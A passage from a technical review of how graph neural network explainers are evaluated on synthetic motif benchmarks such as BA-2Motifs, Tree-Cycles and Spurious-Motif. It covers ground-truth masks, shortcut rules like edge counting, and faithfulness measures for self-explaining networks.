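where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain, and with four classes and natural logarithms it is at most 1.39. If the house is the best explanation, it should produce the lowest entropy. The averages were:

| Position in the house | Entropy from the house alone | Entropy from the receptive field | Entropy from the target node alone |
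|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Bottom | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.24 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues conclude that the house is not consistently better than these trivial alternatives. This is true only because the house loses one comparison, to the receptive field, by 0.03. The entropies are also surprisingly high. For top nodes, the entropy is 1.31 even with the full receptive field, so the network was barely more certain than if it had assigned all four classes equal probability, and there is not much of a decision to explain.

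For middle nodes on the left side, the researchers also tested two smaller parts of the house, the triangle at the top and the square at the bottom. Both had entropies about as low as the full house's, and both usually led to the correct prediction. By this test, the mask includes more of the house than the network needs to classify these nodes.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a motif search as a remedy. For each class and each trained network, the evaluator tries several candidate motifs around the target node, computes the entropy and accuracy of the resulting predictions, and uses the best candidate as the ground truth. Unlike a fixed mask, this ground truth could differ between two networks trained on the same data.

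The search can only find motifs on the evaluator's list, so it may miss a rule about node degrees. It also shows which parts are sufficient, not which parts the network uses. If the network responds to both the triangle and the square, either may be enough alone, and choosing one as the ground truth would penalise an explainer that correctly reported both.

Choosing the ground truth largely by entropy is also circular. It favours GNNExplainer, which looks for a small subgraph that gives the prediction low entropy, over explainers with other objectives. The researchers go too far in saying that the search ensures that the ground truth for a particular network is known.

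They also criticise how evaluators choose the size of an explanation. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the planted motif, which gives the explainer information it would not have on real data. Even with that advantage, GNNExplainer's explanations often fail to preserve the prediction, which is evidence against the explainer whether or not the ground-truth mask is right. When Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only the six highest-scoring edges, the network's predicted label changed in 66% of cases for top nodes and 19% over all of BA-Shapes.

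They recommend replacing AUROC with the area under the precision–recall curve, because a motif contains very few of the edges within reach. If 100 of 1,500 other edges rank above all six edges of a house, the AUROC is still 0.93. The area under the precision–recall curve would be low in this case, but it uses the same mask and would still penalise an explainer for correctly leaving out part of the motif.

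### How PageRank finds the motif

If the mask is just the area around the target node, an explainer can do well without examining the network. *GraphFramEx*, a 2022 framework for evaluating explainers on node classification, included personalised PageRank as a baseline. This baseline performed best on the widely used synthetic benchmarks and took very little computing time.

Personalised PageRank imagines a walker that starts at the target node $v$. At each step, the walker returns to $v$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. A node's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there:

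$$\pi(u) = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[u=v] + (1-\alpha)\sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{\pi(w)}{d_w}$$

Here $d_w$ is the degree of node $w$. The formula does not use the trained network. It finds planted motifs because the target is inside one, and usually only one edge leads out of it. A walker that leaves could soon be at any of many base nodes, so each receives a low score.

Tree-Cycles shows how well this works. Take a cycle attached to an inner node of a large binary tree, with no extra edges, and let the target be the cycle node farthest from the tree. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the scores are:

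| Node | Edges from the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.29 |
| Its two neighbours | 1 | 0.16 each |
| The next two cycle nodes | 2 | 0.09 each |
| The joining node | 3 | 0.09 |
| The tree node it joins | 4 | 0.03 |

All six cycle nodes rank above every tree node, so PageRank matches the mask perfectly. The same is true for every other target in the cycle except the joining node, for which one tree node ranks in the top six. The average match over the six possible targets is 0.97, while GraphChef's explanations of its own recipe matched the masks at only 0.84.

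PageRank may still identify some of what a network uses, since a GNN collects information from nearby nodes and proximity is a reasonable first guess about importance. But like leaf deletion on BA-2Motifs, PageRank produces the same result whatever the network does. A high score should therefore count as evidence that an explainer has found a network's rule only if it is higher than PageRank's.

*GraphFramEx* found that gradient-based methods did best on more complex graphs with informative node features, although no method was best on every criterion. A ranking from the synthetic benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to choosing an explainer for real data.

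### Later use of the three datasets

Researchers used the datasets despite these problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists six papers that used BA-Shapes, three that used Tree-Cycles and three that used Tree-Grid. It says that carefully generating synthetic data can ensure a unique causal relation between the input and the label. Tree-Cycles is a counterexample because cycle membership and the degrees of nearby nodes each predict the label almost perfectly.

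*GISExplainer* (2024), which introduces an explainer based on game theory, used all three datasets again. One of the networks it explained was a two-layer GIN, in which each node's state depends only on nodes within two edges of it. For a corner of a Tree-Grid motif, three of the nine nodes in the mask are farther away. No faithful explanation of the network's prediction for that corner can therefore include the whole mask, whatever rule the network learned.

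It is unclear how widely researchers still used these three datasets in 2025 and 2026, but planted motifs in general remained common enough to attract criticism. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) object that a model may have learned patterns other than the human-defined ones, and argue that explanations should reflect the model's behaviour. They evaluated eight explainers on ten tasks without ground-truth masks.

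To compute pertinence, their measure of faithfulness, they remove edges one at a time in the order the explanation ranks them, until the prediction changes or they reach a limit. At each step, they compare the network's output with its output after removing the same number of edges in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the output more, averaged over many random orders. Ties count against the explanation, so a random ranking scores at most 0.5 on average.

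Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used explainers gave stable results across repeated runs but had very low pertinence. On Tree-Cycles, an explanation that ranked the edges on the far side of the cycle first would score lower on pertinence if removing those edges did not affect the prediction, but including them would raise its score against the planted mask.

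## A network that accepts shapes other than the planted one

PageRank and most explainers score parts of a graph that already exists. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, instead used a trained network to construct new graphs. Their method looks for a graph that scores as high as possible for a class, so it can find patterns that no graph in the dataset contains. One of their networks classified 99.64% of its test graphs correctly, but it also accepted shapes other than the planted motif.

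That network learned from Motif, a dataset with five classes. Four of the classes each have a motif: a house, a House-X (a house with both diagonals of its square), and complete graphs of four and five nodes, in which every node is joined to every other. Nodes come in five colours. The base graphs come from a public collection and have 10 to 100 randomly coloured nodes. Graphs in the fifth class, "Others", contain one of the four motifs with a random edge missing.

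This design is more careful than that of BA-2Motifs. The base graphs vary so much in size that the total number of edges reveals little about a graph's class, and the near misses in "Others" prevent a network from accepting every dense patch of nodes as a motif. The network was an ordinary three-layer graph convolutional network with mean pooling.

### Generating a graph for each class

For a class $c$, GNNInterpreter searches for a graph $G$ that maximises

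$$L(G) = \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G),\, \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the network's score for class $c$ before conversion to probabilities, $\psi(G)$ is the pooled state of the graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average pooled state of the training graphs in that class. The second term, with weight $\mu$, is meant to keep the result similar to real members of the class, because a graph can get a very high score without resembling anything in the training data.

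An edge is either present or absent, so it has no gradient. GNNInterpreter therefore gives every possible edge a probability, adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent with a penalty on large graphs, and samples graphs from them.

For the house and the five-node complete graph, the generated graphs matched the planted motif. For House-X and the four-node complete graph, they did not, yet the network still assigned them to the target class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen compared these graphs with the real motifs and wrote down what they had in common:

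- **Complete-4:** every node has three neighbours in different colours.
- **House-X:** the orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, not counting the purple node, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours in different colours.

Both rules are looser than the motifs, because other shapes also satisfy them.

### Seven false shapes and eight more

Wang and Shen found eight shapes that satisfy the Complete-4 rule. One is the real motif, and the correct label for the other seven is "Others". They attached each shape in turn to the same node of each of 5,000 base graphs. They did the same for House-X with nine shapes, eight of them false.

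| Shape attached | Graphs classified as having the motif |
|---|---|
| Complete-4, real motif | 5,000 of 5,000 (100%) |
| Complete-4, six of the false shapes | 2,969 to 3,033 each (59–61%) |
| Complete-4, seventh false shape | 2 (0.04%) |
| House-X, real motif | 4,990 (99.8%) |
| House-X, eight false shapes | 2,749 to 4,403 each (55–88%) |

Across all the false shapes, the error rate was 51% for Complete-4 and 66% for House-X, compared with 0.4% on the test set. The test set could not reveal this weakness because its near misses are all motifs with one edge missing.

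Part of the confusion may be unavoidable for a network of this type. If each pair of opposite corners of a cube is given one of the four colours in the complete graph, every corner has three neighbours, one in each of the other colours, exactly as in the complete graph. Message passing starts from the colours and combines only neighbours' states, so after any number of layers a red corner of the cube has the same state as the red node of the complete graph. With mean pooling, the network must give the two shapes the same output when they stand alone. When they are attached to a base graph, the cube makes up a larger share of the average than the complete graph does, so the outputs can differ. The nearly equal rates for six of the false shapes would make sense if swapping one for another barely changed the network's output and the base graph determined the answer.

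Wang and Shen's results show that the network accepts many shapes other than the motif and that the rule helped to find them. These findings do not fully support their conclusion that their reading of the network was correct. The rule is incomplete, because the seventh shape satisfies it but almost never passes, while the real motif passes every time. The experiment also lacks a control using shapes of similar size and colouring that break the rule, which would show whether the rule matters or whether the network accepts many unfamiliar dense shapes.

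Unlike with the average-degree rule, the four nodes in the ground-truth mask may well be the ones the network uses here, so an explainer that marks them may be justified in getting a perfect score. But the same marks would fit both a network that accepts only the complete graph and one that also accepts a cube. Node scores can show which nodes the network uses without showing which of their properties it uses.

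### An attempt to reproduce the rule

Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues (2024) repeated much of this work in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*. They confirmed the network's accuracy, measuring 0.997 for the original and an average of 0.991 for retrained copies. The generator was much less reliable. They ran it 100 times per class with different random starts and counted a run as good if its graphs had an average probability of at least 0.9 for the target class. Only 6 runs were good for Complete-4 and 11 for House-X.

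The graphs that did reach a probability of 1 were larger than the published ones, and Vasilcoiu and colleagues could not infer a rule from them, so they did not repeat the test with false shapes. They could have repeated it without a new rule by attaching the original shapes to new base graphs. GNNInterpreter's generator is too unreliable to be a good tool for finding rival rules, but this does not affect the counts in the table, which require only a network and a set of shapes. *GIN-Graph* (2025), which introduces a later generator, reports better graphs than GNNInterpreter's for every class in Motif, so the problem may lie more with GNNInterpreter than with the general idea.

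### Building graphs on which two rules disagree

The test with false shapes is an example of a general method that needs no explainer. The evaluator writes down the intended rule and a plausible alternative, builds graphs on which the two rules give different labels, and checks which label the network predicts.

On BA-2Motifs, an obvious feature that a network could use instead of the motif is the total number of edges, which is 25 for every cycle graph and 26 for every house graph. Removing one base edge from a house graph lowers the total to 25 but keeps the house intact, and adding an edge between two base nodes of a cycle graph raises it to 26 but keeps the cycle intact. Each house graph has 19 possible removals and each cycle graph has 171 possible additions, so the 1,000 graphs provide plenty of test cases.

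The same two changes can also identify a third rule, which counts independent loops and answers "house" if there are at least two:

| Decision rule | House graph, one base edge removed | Cycle graph, one base edge added |
|---|---|---|
| Counts edges | cycle | house |
| Counts loops | house | house |
| Recognises the motif | house | cycle |

An edge counter changes its answer on both kinds of graph. A loop counter changes its answer only on the second kind, because the first kind are trees, which have no loops to remove. A motif detector doesn't change its answer on either kind.

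Deleting a leaf and its edge distinguishes between two ways a network might count edges. A house graph then has 24 nodes and 25 edges. A network that compares the total degree with a fixed cut-off of 51 computes 50 and predicts "cycle". A network that uses the average degree computes 2.08, the same as before the deletion, and predicts "house".

Wang and Shen also used a graded version of the method on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Researchers often treat the NO₂ group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, as the correct explanation for the mutagenic class. Wang and Shen attached 15 nodes to each of 1,000 small random graphs and arranged them into anything from zero to five NO₂ groups:

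| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as mutagenic | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 24.2% | 60.4% | 92.9% |

The share of graphs classified as mutagenic rises gradually with the number of NO₂ groups and passes half only at four. If the network's rule were "contains an NO₂ group", the share would jump at one. On these graphs, the network responds to the amount of NO₂ and predicts non-mutagenic by default. But the graphs are not real molecules, and the cut-off could be different for real molecules.

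### When a changed answer has another cause

This problem affects every test of this kind. If two rules agree on every graph a benchmark's generator can produce, they can disagree only on graphs it cannot produce. On such an unfamiliar graph, the network's answer may depend on something that neither rule describes.

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues raise the same objection to common measures of faithfulness, which delete either the explanation or everything else and record how much the prediction changes. On MUTAG, the explanation may be two edges, far smaller than any molecule in the training set.

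Vasilcoiu and colleagues generated a House-X graph that matched the planted motif exactly, but the network gave it a probability of only 0.62. In training, the motif had always been attached to a base graph, so a low probability for the motif on its own does not prove that the network fails to recognise it.

Changing one edge alters a graph much less than cutting it down to its motif, but it can still produce a graph unlike those in training. The base graph in BA-2Motifs is a tree, so removing any of its edges splits the graph in two, whereas every training graph is connected. If the network then changes its prediction to "cycle", either the lower edge count or the split could be the cause.

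Controls can help to separate such causes:

- **Restore the count but keep the split.** After removing a base edge, add a new one within one of the two pieces. An edge counter should return to "house". A network that still answers "cycle" is reacting to something else.
- **Move a leaf.** Detach a leaf from one base node and attach it to another. The graph stays connected, the motif stays intact, and the number of edges is the same. None of the three rules in the table predicts a change.

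The pattern over many altered graphs is better evidence than any one answer. An intermediate rate, such as the 60% for Complete-4, suggests that the network combines several properties or that the evaluator has not yet found the network's rule.

### Single edits that change the prediction on BA-2Motifs

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) compares counterfactual explainers, but it also contains results of this kind for BA-2Motifs. The network was a three-layer graph convolutional network with mean pooling and 98% accuracy.

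Their simplest baseline tried combinations of edge removals and additions, smallest first, until the prediction changed. A single edit was always enough, and it lowered the network's confidence in its original answer by 0.82 on average, so these were not borderline cases.

Only 60% of the edits touched a motif node. In the other 40% of graphs, adding or removing an edge between two base nodes changed the prediction, even though the motif and its connection to the base stayed intact. Such an edit would not change the prediction of a network that only recognised houses or cycles.

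A network that only counted edges would change its answer after any removal from a house graph or any addition to a cycle graph. If the search tried edits in random order, it would then touch the motif in 27% of removals (7 of the 26 possible) and 38% of additions (104 of 275). The observed 60% is between these figures and the 100% expected of a motif detector. The network may use both the edge count and the motif, or the search order may have favoured edges near the motif.

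Villia and colleagues use the share of edits that touch the motif as a measure of an explainer's quality. In a later comparison of explainers, they write that altering the prediction "requires modifying the motif itself". The baseline's results contradict this for the network tested. An explainer that reports an edit outside the motif scores lower even when the edit changes the prediction, so the assumption behind the planted mask also distorts the evaluation of counterfactual explainers.

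### The three-class version of BA-2Motifs

Villia and colleagues built the three-class version of BA-2Motifs, in which a third of the graphs lack a motif edge, to test explainers on incomplete motifs. The third class weakens the edge-count shortcut but does not eliminate it:

| Graph | Edges | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle with an edge missing | 24 | incomplete |
| Intact cycle | 25 | cycle |
| House with an edge missing | 25 | incomplete |
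| Intact house | 26 | house |

Graphs with 24 or 26 edges still have only one possible label, so the count is ambiguous only at 25, where the best guess is "cycle". If the three classes are equally large and half of the incomplete motifs were houses, this guess is wrong for a sixth of all graphs, and a classifier that only counts edges has an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.83.

The trained network's accuracy fell from 0.98 on two classes to 0.82 on three, which is close to that figure. The exact proportions are uncertain. Removing one edge from a third of the graphs should lower the average number of edges from 25.49 to about 25.16, but Villia and colleagues report 25.23. An edge counter could reach about 0.87 if fewer than a third of the graphs lost an edge, or about 0.77 if instead most of the incomplete motifs were houses. With 100 test graphs, an accuracy of 0.82 is compatible with any of these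 values.

The search again found a single edit that changed each prediction, but this time only 24% of those edits touched the motif. That is slightly below the range expected of an edge counter and far below what a motif detector would produce. Together with the accuracy, this suggests that the network relied largely on the number of edges. Breaking down its errors would be a simple further check, because an edge counter would label every incomplete house "cycle" and make no other mistakes.

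To do better than an edge counter, a network has to tell an intact cycle from an incomplete house. What remains of the house depends on which edge is missing. With the earlier names for its nodes (r for the tip of the roof, a and b for the corners under it, and c and d for the corners on the ground), the possibilities are:

| Missing edge | What remains | Share of incomplete houses |
|---|---|---|
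| r–a or r–b | a square with one node hanging from it | 1/3 |
| a–c, b–d or c–d | a triangle with two more nodes attached | 1/2 |
| a–b | a five-node cycle | 1/6 |

In most cases the network can use the loop's length, which is three or four instead of five, but this is harder to compute by message passing than a sum of degrees. In the last case there is no difference for the network to use.

Villia and colleagues describe the removal as random and mention no exception for the edge a–b. If there is no exception and the classes are equal in size, about 1 in 36 graphs would be labelled "incomplete" despite containing an intact cycle. A network that recognised every shape perfectly would then have an expected accuracy of about 97%, because it would correctly find a cycle in those graphs and the benchmark would count its answer as an error.

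## Networks that produce their own explanation

In the cases so far, the explainer and the network were separate, so a low score against the planted motif could be the fault of either. A self-explainable GNN produces an explanation as part of each prediction. It has two parts, which researchers train together. The extractor $e$, itself a GNN, gives every node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the high-scoring ones form a subgraph. The classifier $g$ then predicts the label from that subgraph:

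$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

A graph network that produces its own explanation gives it as a subgraph. To keep the subgraph small, designers usually add a penalty to the classification loss or limit the subgraph's size. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. SMGNN adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the relevance scores. GSAT pulls every relevance score towards a baseline $r$, so that only useful parts of the graph are worth scoring above it. DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph.

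The subgraph may not be the reason for the prediction, even if the classifier receives only the subgraph. The extractor receives the whole graph, and the explanation does not show how it selected the subgraph.

Suppose an extractor for BA-2Motifs finds the five motif nodes by deleting leaves and also adds up all the degrees. It scores the motif nodes 1 if the total is 52 and 0.9 if it is 50, and scores all other nodes 0. The classifier predicts "house" if the highest score is 1 and "cycle" otherwise. Accuracy and AUROC are both perfect, yet the label depends only on the total degree, as in the handwritten network. Agreement with the planted motif therefore shows that the extractor can locate the motif, but the label may still depend on something else.

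### How a subgraph can carry the label

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. In its artificial dataset, RBGV, each graph contains a random mixture of red and blue nodes and is labelled 1 if it has more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, with no edges. Since both are always present, neither gives information about the label.

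A self-explainable network can still solve the task with explanations that contain only the violet or the green node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node if not. The classifier predicts 1 for violet and 0 for green. The selected node therefore encodes an answer the extractor has already computed. Swapping violet and green in both the extractor and the classifier would give the same predictions with the opposite explanations.

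The training objective can favour such codes because they are small. For SMGNN, each fully selected node in a graph of $|V|$ nodes adds $\lambda/|V|$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Selecting the whole motif in BA-2Motifs therefore adds $5\lambda/25 = 0.20\lambda$. An extractor that computes the label from the total degree could select one node for "cycle" and two joined nodes for "house", adding only $0.04\lambda$ or $0.08\lambda$. Every graph in the dataset contains both patterns, so neither is evidence for a label, but the classifier can distinguish them perfectly.

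Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this for several designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. If each class has a code no larger than the real evidence, some network that uses the codes has an expected loss no higher than that of a network that selects the evidence. The proof assumes that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections and never returns an empty one. It shows that such a network exists, but not that training will produce it.

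### What faithfulness measures detect

Several existing faithfulness measures test an explanation's sufficiency, which means that the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. They differ in what they alter. The table applies three of them, and a fourth that Azzolin and colleagues propose, to the green and violet explanations:

| Measure | What it alters outside the explanation | Green node selected | Violet node selected |
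|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | Removes everything | accepts | rejects |
| Robust fidelity minus | Deletes random edges | accepts | accepts |
| Suf | Substitutes the rest of another graph with the same label | accepts | accepts |
| EST | Removes random nodes and edges | can reject | can reject |

Fidelity minus keeps only the selected node, so there are no red or blue nodes to count. The extractor treats the tie as "not more blue" and selects green, which preserves label 0 but changes label 1. Deleting edges has no effect because the network only counts nodes. Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label also preserves the answer.

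Measures of necessity, which remove the explanation instead, don't help. The classifier depends on the code it receives, so removing the green node disturbs the prediction and makes the node look important.

The proposed measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST), takes the largest change in the prediction over all subgraphs that still contain the explanation $R$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

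Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If a graph has five red and three blue nodes, removing three red ones changes the majority, so the explanation fails. Testing every subgraph would take too long, so the researchers tried 50 random ones per graph.

Azzolin and colleagues also showed that someone who controls training can cause the failure on purpose, even with explanations that closely match a human-defined mask. They took networks with known unfaithful explanations and measured how many of these explanations each test rejected. As a control, they ran the tests on explanations that contained everything needed for the prediction. The ranges below cover three architectures. MNISTsp is a dataset of handwritten digits in which each node is a patch of the image.

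| Measure | RBGV, unfaithful | RBGV, sufficient | MNISTsp, unfaithful | MNISTsp, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | 12–32% | 1% | 65–93% | 1–22% |
| Robust fidelity minus | 0–11% | 0–1% | 99% | 1–15% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 76–93% | 99% | 35–86% |
| EST | 48–49% | 1% | 100% | 1–7% |

Suf reverses the comparison on RBGV. A sufficient explanation of a graph with a blue majority consists of all its blue nodes. Suf then adds the red nodes of another graph, which may outnumber the blue nodes and change the answer.

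EST does best overall, but it misses half of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV. Its random search is a likely reason. In a graph with 80 blue and 20 red nodes, removing about half of the nodes at random leaves roughly 40 blue and 10 red, so 50 attempts are very unlikely to reverse the majority. More attempts raised the rejection rate to about 65% for one architecture. An evaluator who suspected that the network was counting colours could remove the blue nodes instead.

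EST also never adds anything to a graph. On BA-2Motifs, it could expose the total-degree rule in house graphs, where removing any base edge changes the prediction. In cycle graphs, removals only lower a total degree already below the cut-off, so the explanation would pass. Like other tests that alter the graph, EST can reject a faithful explanation. The researchers accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a missed failure.

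### Results from ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained networks without steering their explanations towards any particular nodes. Besides RBGV and MNISTsp, they used the MUTAG molecules and SST2P, which represents sentences as graphs labelled by sentiment. Every SST2P graph has one comma and one full stop as isolated nodes. The last three columns give the share of explanations that each measure rejected:

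| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fidelity minus | Robust fidelity minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | 95.5% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% | 36.8% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% | 50.3% |
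| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 14.4% |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 4.4% |

DIR also ran on MNISTsp and MUTAG, but its accuracy was too low for its explanations to be worth testing.

Some networks did learn codes. In one run on RBGV, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for one class and nothing for the other. Fidelity minus rejected none of the explanations tested in that run, while EST rejected 99%. On SST2P, DIR often selected punctuation for negative sentences and words such as "the" for positive ones. GSAT's explanations on RBGV were less strange. They were usually a single red or blue node, but one blue node cannot show that blue is in the majority.

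Other networks did much better. SMGNN selected emotional words on SST2P, and GSAT selected the digit on MNISTsp. However, GSAT's perfect result on SST2P means little, because it returned the whole sentence and EST cannot detect when an explanation includes too much.

The researchers tuned most of the SMGNN and DIR networks to give smaller explanations than usual, so these networks are not entirely ordinary. On RBGV, for instance, they cut the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1%. These results show what can happen under strong pressure for small explanations. The researchers left GSAT at its usual settings, and EST still rejected over half of GSAT's explanations on RBGV and MUTAG.

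On MNISTsp, comparing SMGNN's explanations with a mask of the digit would have correctly revealed a problem. The explanations highlighted the background and had an AUROC of 0.43 against the digit, compared with 0.83 for GSAT. This low score is informative because background patches are a poor reason for naming a digit.

In a different check, Tai and colleagues feed an explanation back into the extractor to see whether it returns the same one. On BA-2Motifs, the motif edges kept their scores while some other edges changed. They take stable scores as a sign that an edge is important to the network, and lower the scores of unstable edges. But stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, if the extractor for RBGV receives only the green node, it selects the green node again.

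### Measures that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues had already found problems with these measures in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025). They prove that changing which alterations a measure allows can change an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits. They also compared three networks on an artificial motif dataset. LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78 when the test could both swap the rest of the graph and delete edges. When the test could only delete edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the reversal illustrates the proof but is weak evidence on its own.

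Their finding about necessity is clearer. When a one-layer network labels the first node in a long chain, only the first edge can affect the prediction. Yet a measure that deletes the whole explanation gives the same score to that edge alone as to the entire chain, which may include a hundred irrelevant edges. The scores match because both deletions cut the first node off from its only neighbour.

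The remedy in the 2025 study is to delete a fixed number of edges, $b$, regardless of the explanation's size. If only one of the explanation's $m$ edges matters, the chance of deleting that edge is $b/m$, which falls as irrelevant edges are added. In an experiment with GSAT, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% lowered the resulting score from 54 to 34. The score from an existing measure, in which each edge is deleted with a fixed probability, rose from 18 to 21.

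Azzolin and colleagues combined their measures of sufficiency and necessity into a faithfulness score from 0 to 100. On one artificial dataset, GSAT was 100% accurate but scored only 35 for faithfulness. The 2025 study attributes low faithfulness partly to leaks, which let information from outside the subgraph reach the classifier. For example, many designs give unselected edges a low weight instead of removing them, or pool the states of all nodes at the end.

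Forcing irrelevant edges to have a weight of exactly 0, to stop the leaks, helped only sometimes. It raised the faithfulness of another design, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on the same dataset, but it cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% on the dataset used to compare sufficiency. Even stopping every leak would not prevent the failure on RBGV, where the classifier receives only the selected node and the extractor does the hidden calculation.

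### Spurious-Motif

The edge-count shortcut in BA-2Motifs was accidental, but Spurious-Motif, a 2022 benchmark, includes a shortcut deliberately to test whether networks avoid it. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's construction. Each graph joins a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif (a cycle, a house or a more complex shape called a crane). The motif alone determines the label. In training, however, each motif appears with one particular base with probability $b$, and with each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$.

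The usual training sets have $b$ equal to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In the test set $b$ is 1/3, so the base gives no information about the motif. A network that learned only the type of base could correctly classify 90% of the training graphs at $b=0.9$, but only a third of the test graphs.

Cai and colleagues try to improve GSAT by applying its extractor repeatedly. After each round, they multiply an edge's new score by its previous one, so an edge that scores 0.9 twice ends at 0.81 and one that scores 0.5 twice ends at 0.25. The classifier receives the final scores. They call this self-reflection. A further version fine-tunes the network so that its scores agree across rounds. AUROC here measures how well the edge scores match the motif:

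| Network | Accuracy, $b=0.5$ | Accuracy, $b=0.7$ | Accuracy, $b=0.9$ | AUROC, $b=0.5$ | AUROC, $b=0.7$ | AUROC, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT with GIN | 52.7% | 49.1% | 44.2% | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.720 |
| With self-reflection | 53.4% | 47.9% | 44.0% | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| With fine-tuning | 54.1% | 49.2% | 42.5% | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.801 |
| Fine-tuned, with PNA instead of GIN | 69.2% | 69.8% | 59.4% | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.811 |

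These may not be the best results to date. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports better accuracy and explanations than earlier methods, including on data with spurious correlations. However, its final classification uses features of the whole graph as well as those of the selected subgraph.

For the GIN, self-reflection and fine-tuning improved the match with the motif much more than the predictions. At $b=0.9$, AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.801, while accuracy stayed within the variation between runs. An accuracy of 42.5% is also low for a network that supposedly found the motif. Suppose it recognises the motif in a share $q$ of the test graphs and follows the base in the rest, where it is right a third of the time. Its accuracy is then

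$$q + \frac{1-q}{3}$$

which equals 0.425 when $q$ is about 0.14. This is only a rough model, because the network could also be making other mistakes. But it shows how far apart locating the motif and using it can be.

One possible reason is that GSAT pulls unselected parts of the graph towards the baseline $r$ instead of 0, so information about the base can still reach the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that even an extractor that selects exactly the right subgraph does not make predictions independent of the base unless that subgraph is also sufficient.

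### Grading the network and grading the explanation

Researchers use overlap with the motif on Spurious-Motif to judge whether a network learned the intended rule. The motif is a fair target for this purpose, because a network that relies on the base will fail when the bases change. It is not a fair target for judging whether an explanation is faithful. Consider a test graph in which a house is attached to a wheel, when most wheels in training came with cranes:

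| What the network uses | What the explanation marks | Prediction | AUROC against the motif | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base | The wheel | crane | 0 | yes |
| The base | The house | crane | 1 | no |
| The motif | The house | house | 1 | yes |
| The motif | The wheel | house | 0 | no |

The explanation in the top row deserves a high grade because it shows exactly what went wrong, even though the network itself deserves a low one. A developer who saw the wheel marked could correct the training data. The explanation in the second row would get a perfect score while hiding the problem.

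If the network classifies by the base, an explanation that marks spurious parts does reflect the model's decision logic, and the fault lies in what the network learned rather than in the explanation. Cai and colleagues blur this distinction when they call the marking of such parts an "explanation-level hallucination" and say that the parts do not reflect the model's true decision logic.

The second row also limits the use of overlap for grading networks. Overlap with the mask would grade the extractor and classifier together, but it shows which rule the network learned only if the explanation is faithful. Test accuracy does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful. The bases in the test set are independent of the motifs, so any accuracy above one third must come from some property of the motif, though that property might be the number of edges rather than the shape.

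The two grades can even move in opposite directions. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the PNA version at $b=0.5$ with GSAT's original loss instead of their own, the overlap AUROC was higher (0.866 instead of 0.826), but the network named the motif less accurately (63.6% instead of 69.2%). To test whether either network's explanations are faithful, an evaluator could keep the marked edges, replace the base with one of another type and see whether the prediction changes.

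## Benchmarks rebuilt so that the planted evidence must be used

An evaluator can test what a network relies on by replacing the base of a Spurious-Motif graph, but has to repeat the test for every network. Some researchers have instead tried to design tasks that a network can solve only with the planted evidence. If such a design worked, the ground-truth mask would be correct for every accurate network, and a score against it would measure faithfulness as well as plausibility.

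### Five pitfalls and three new tasks

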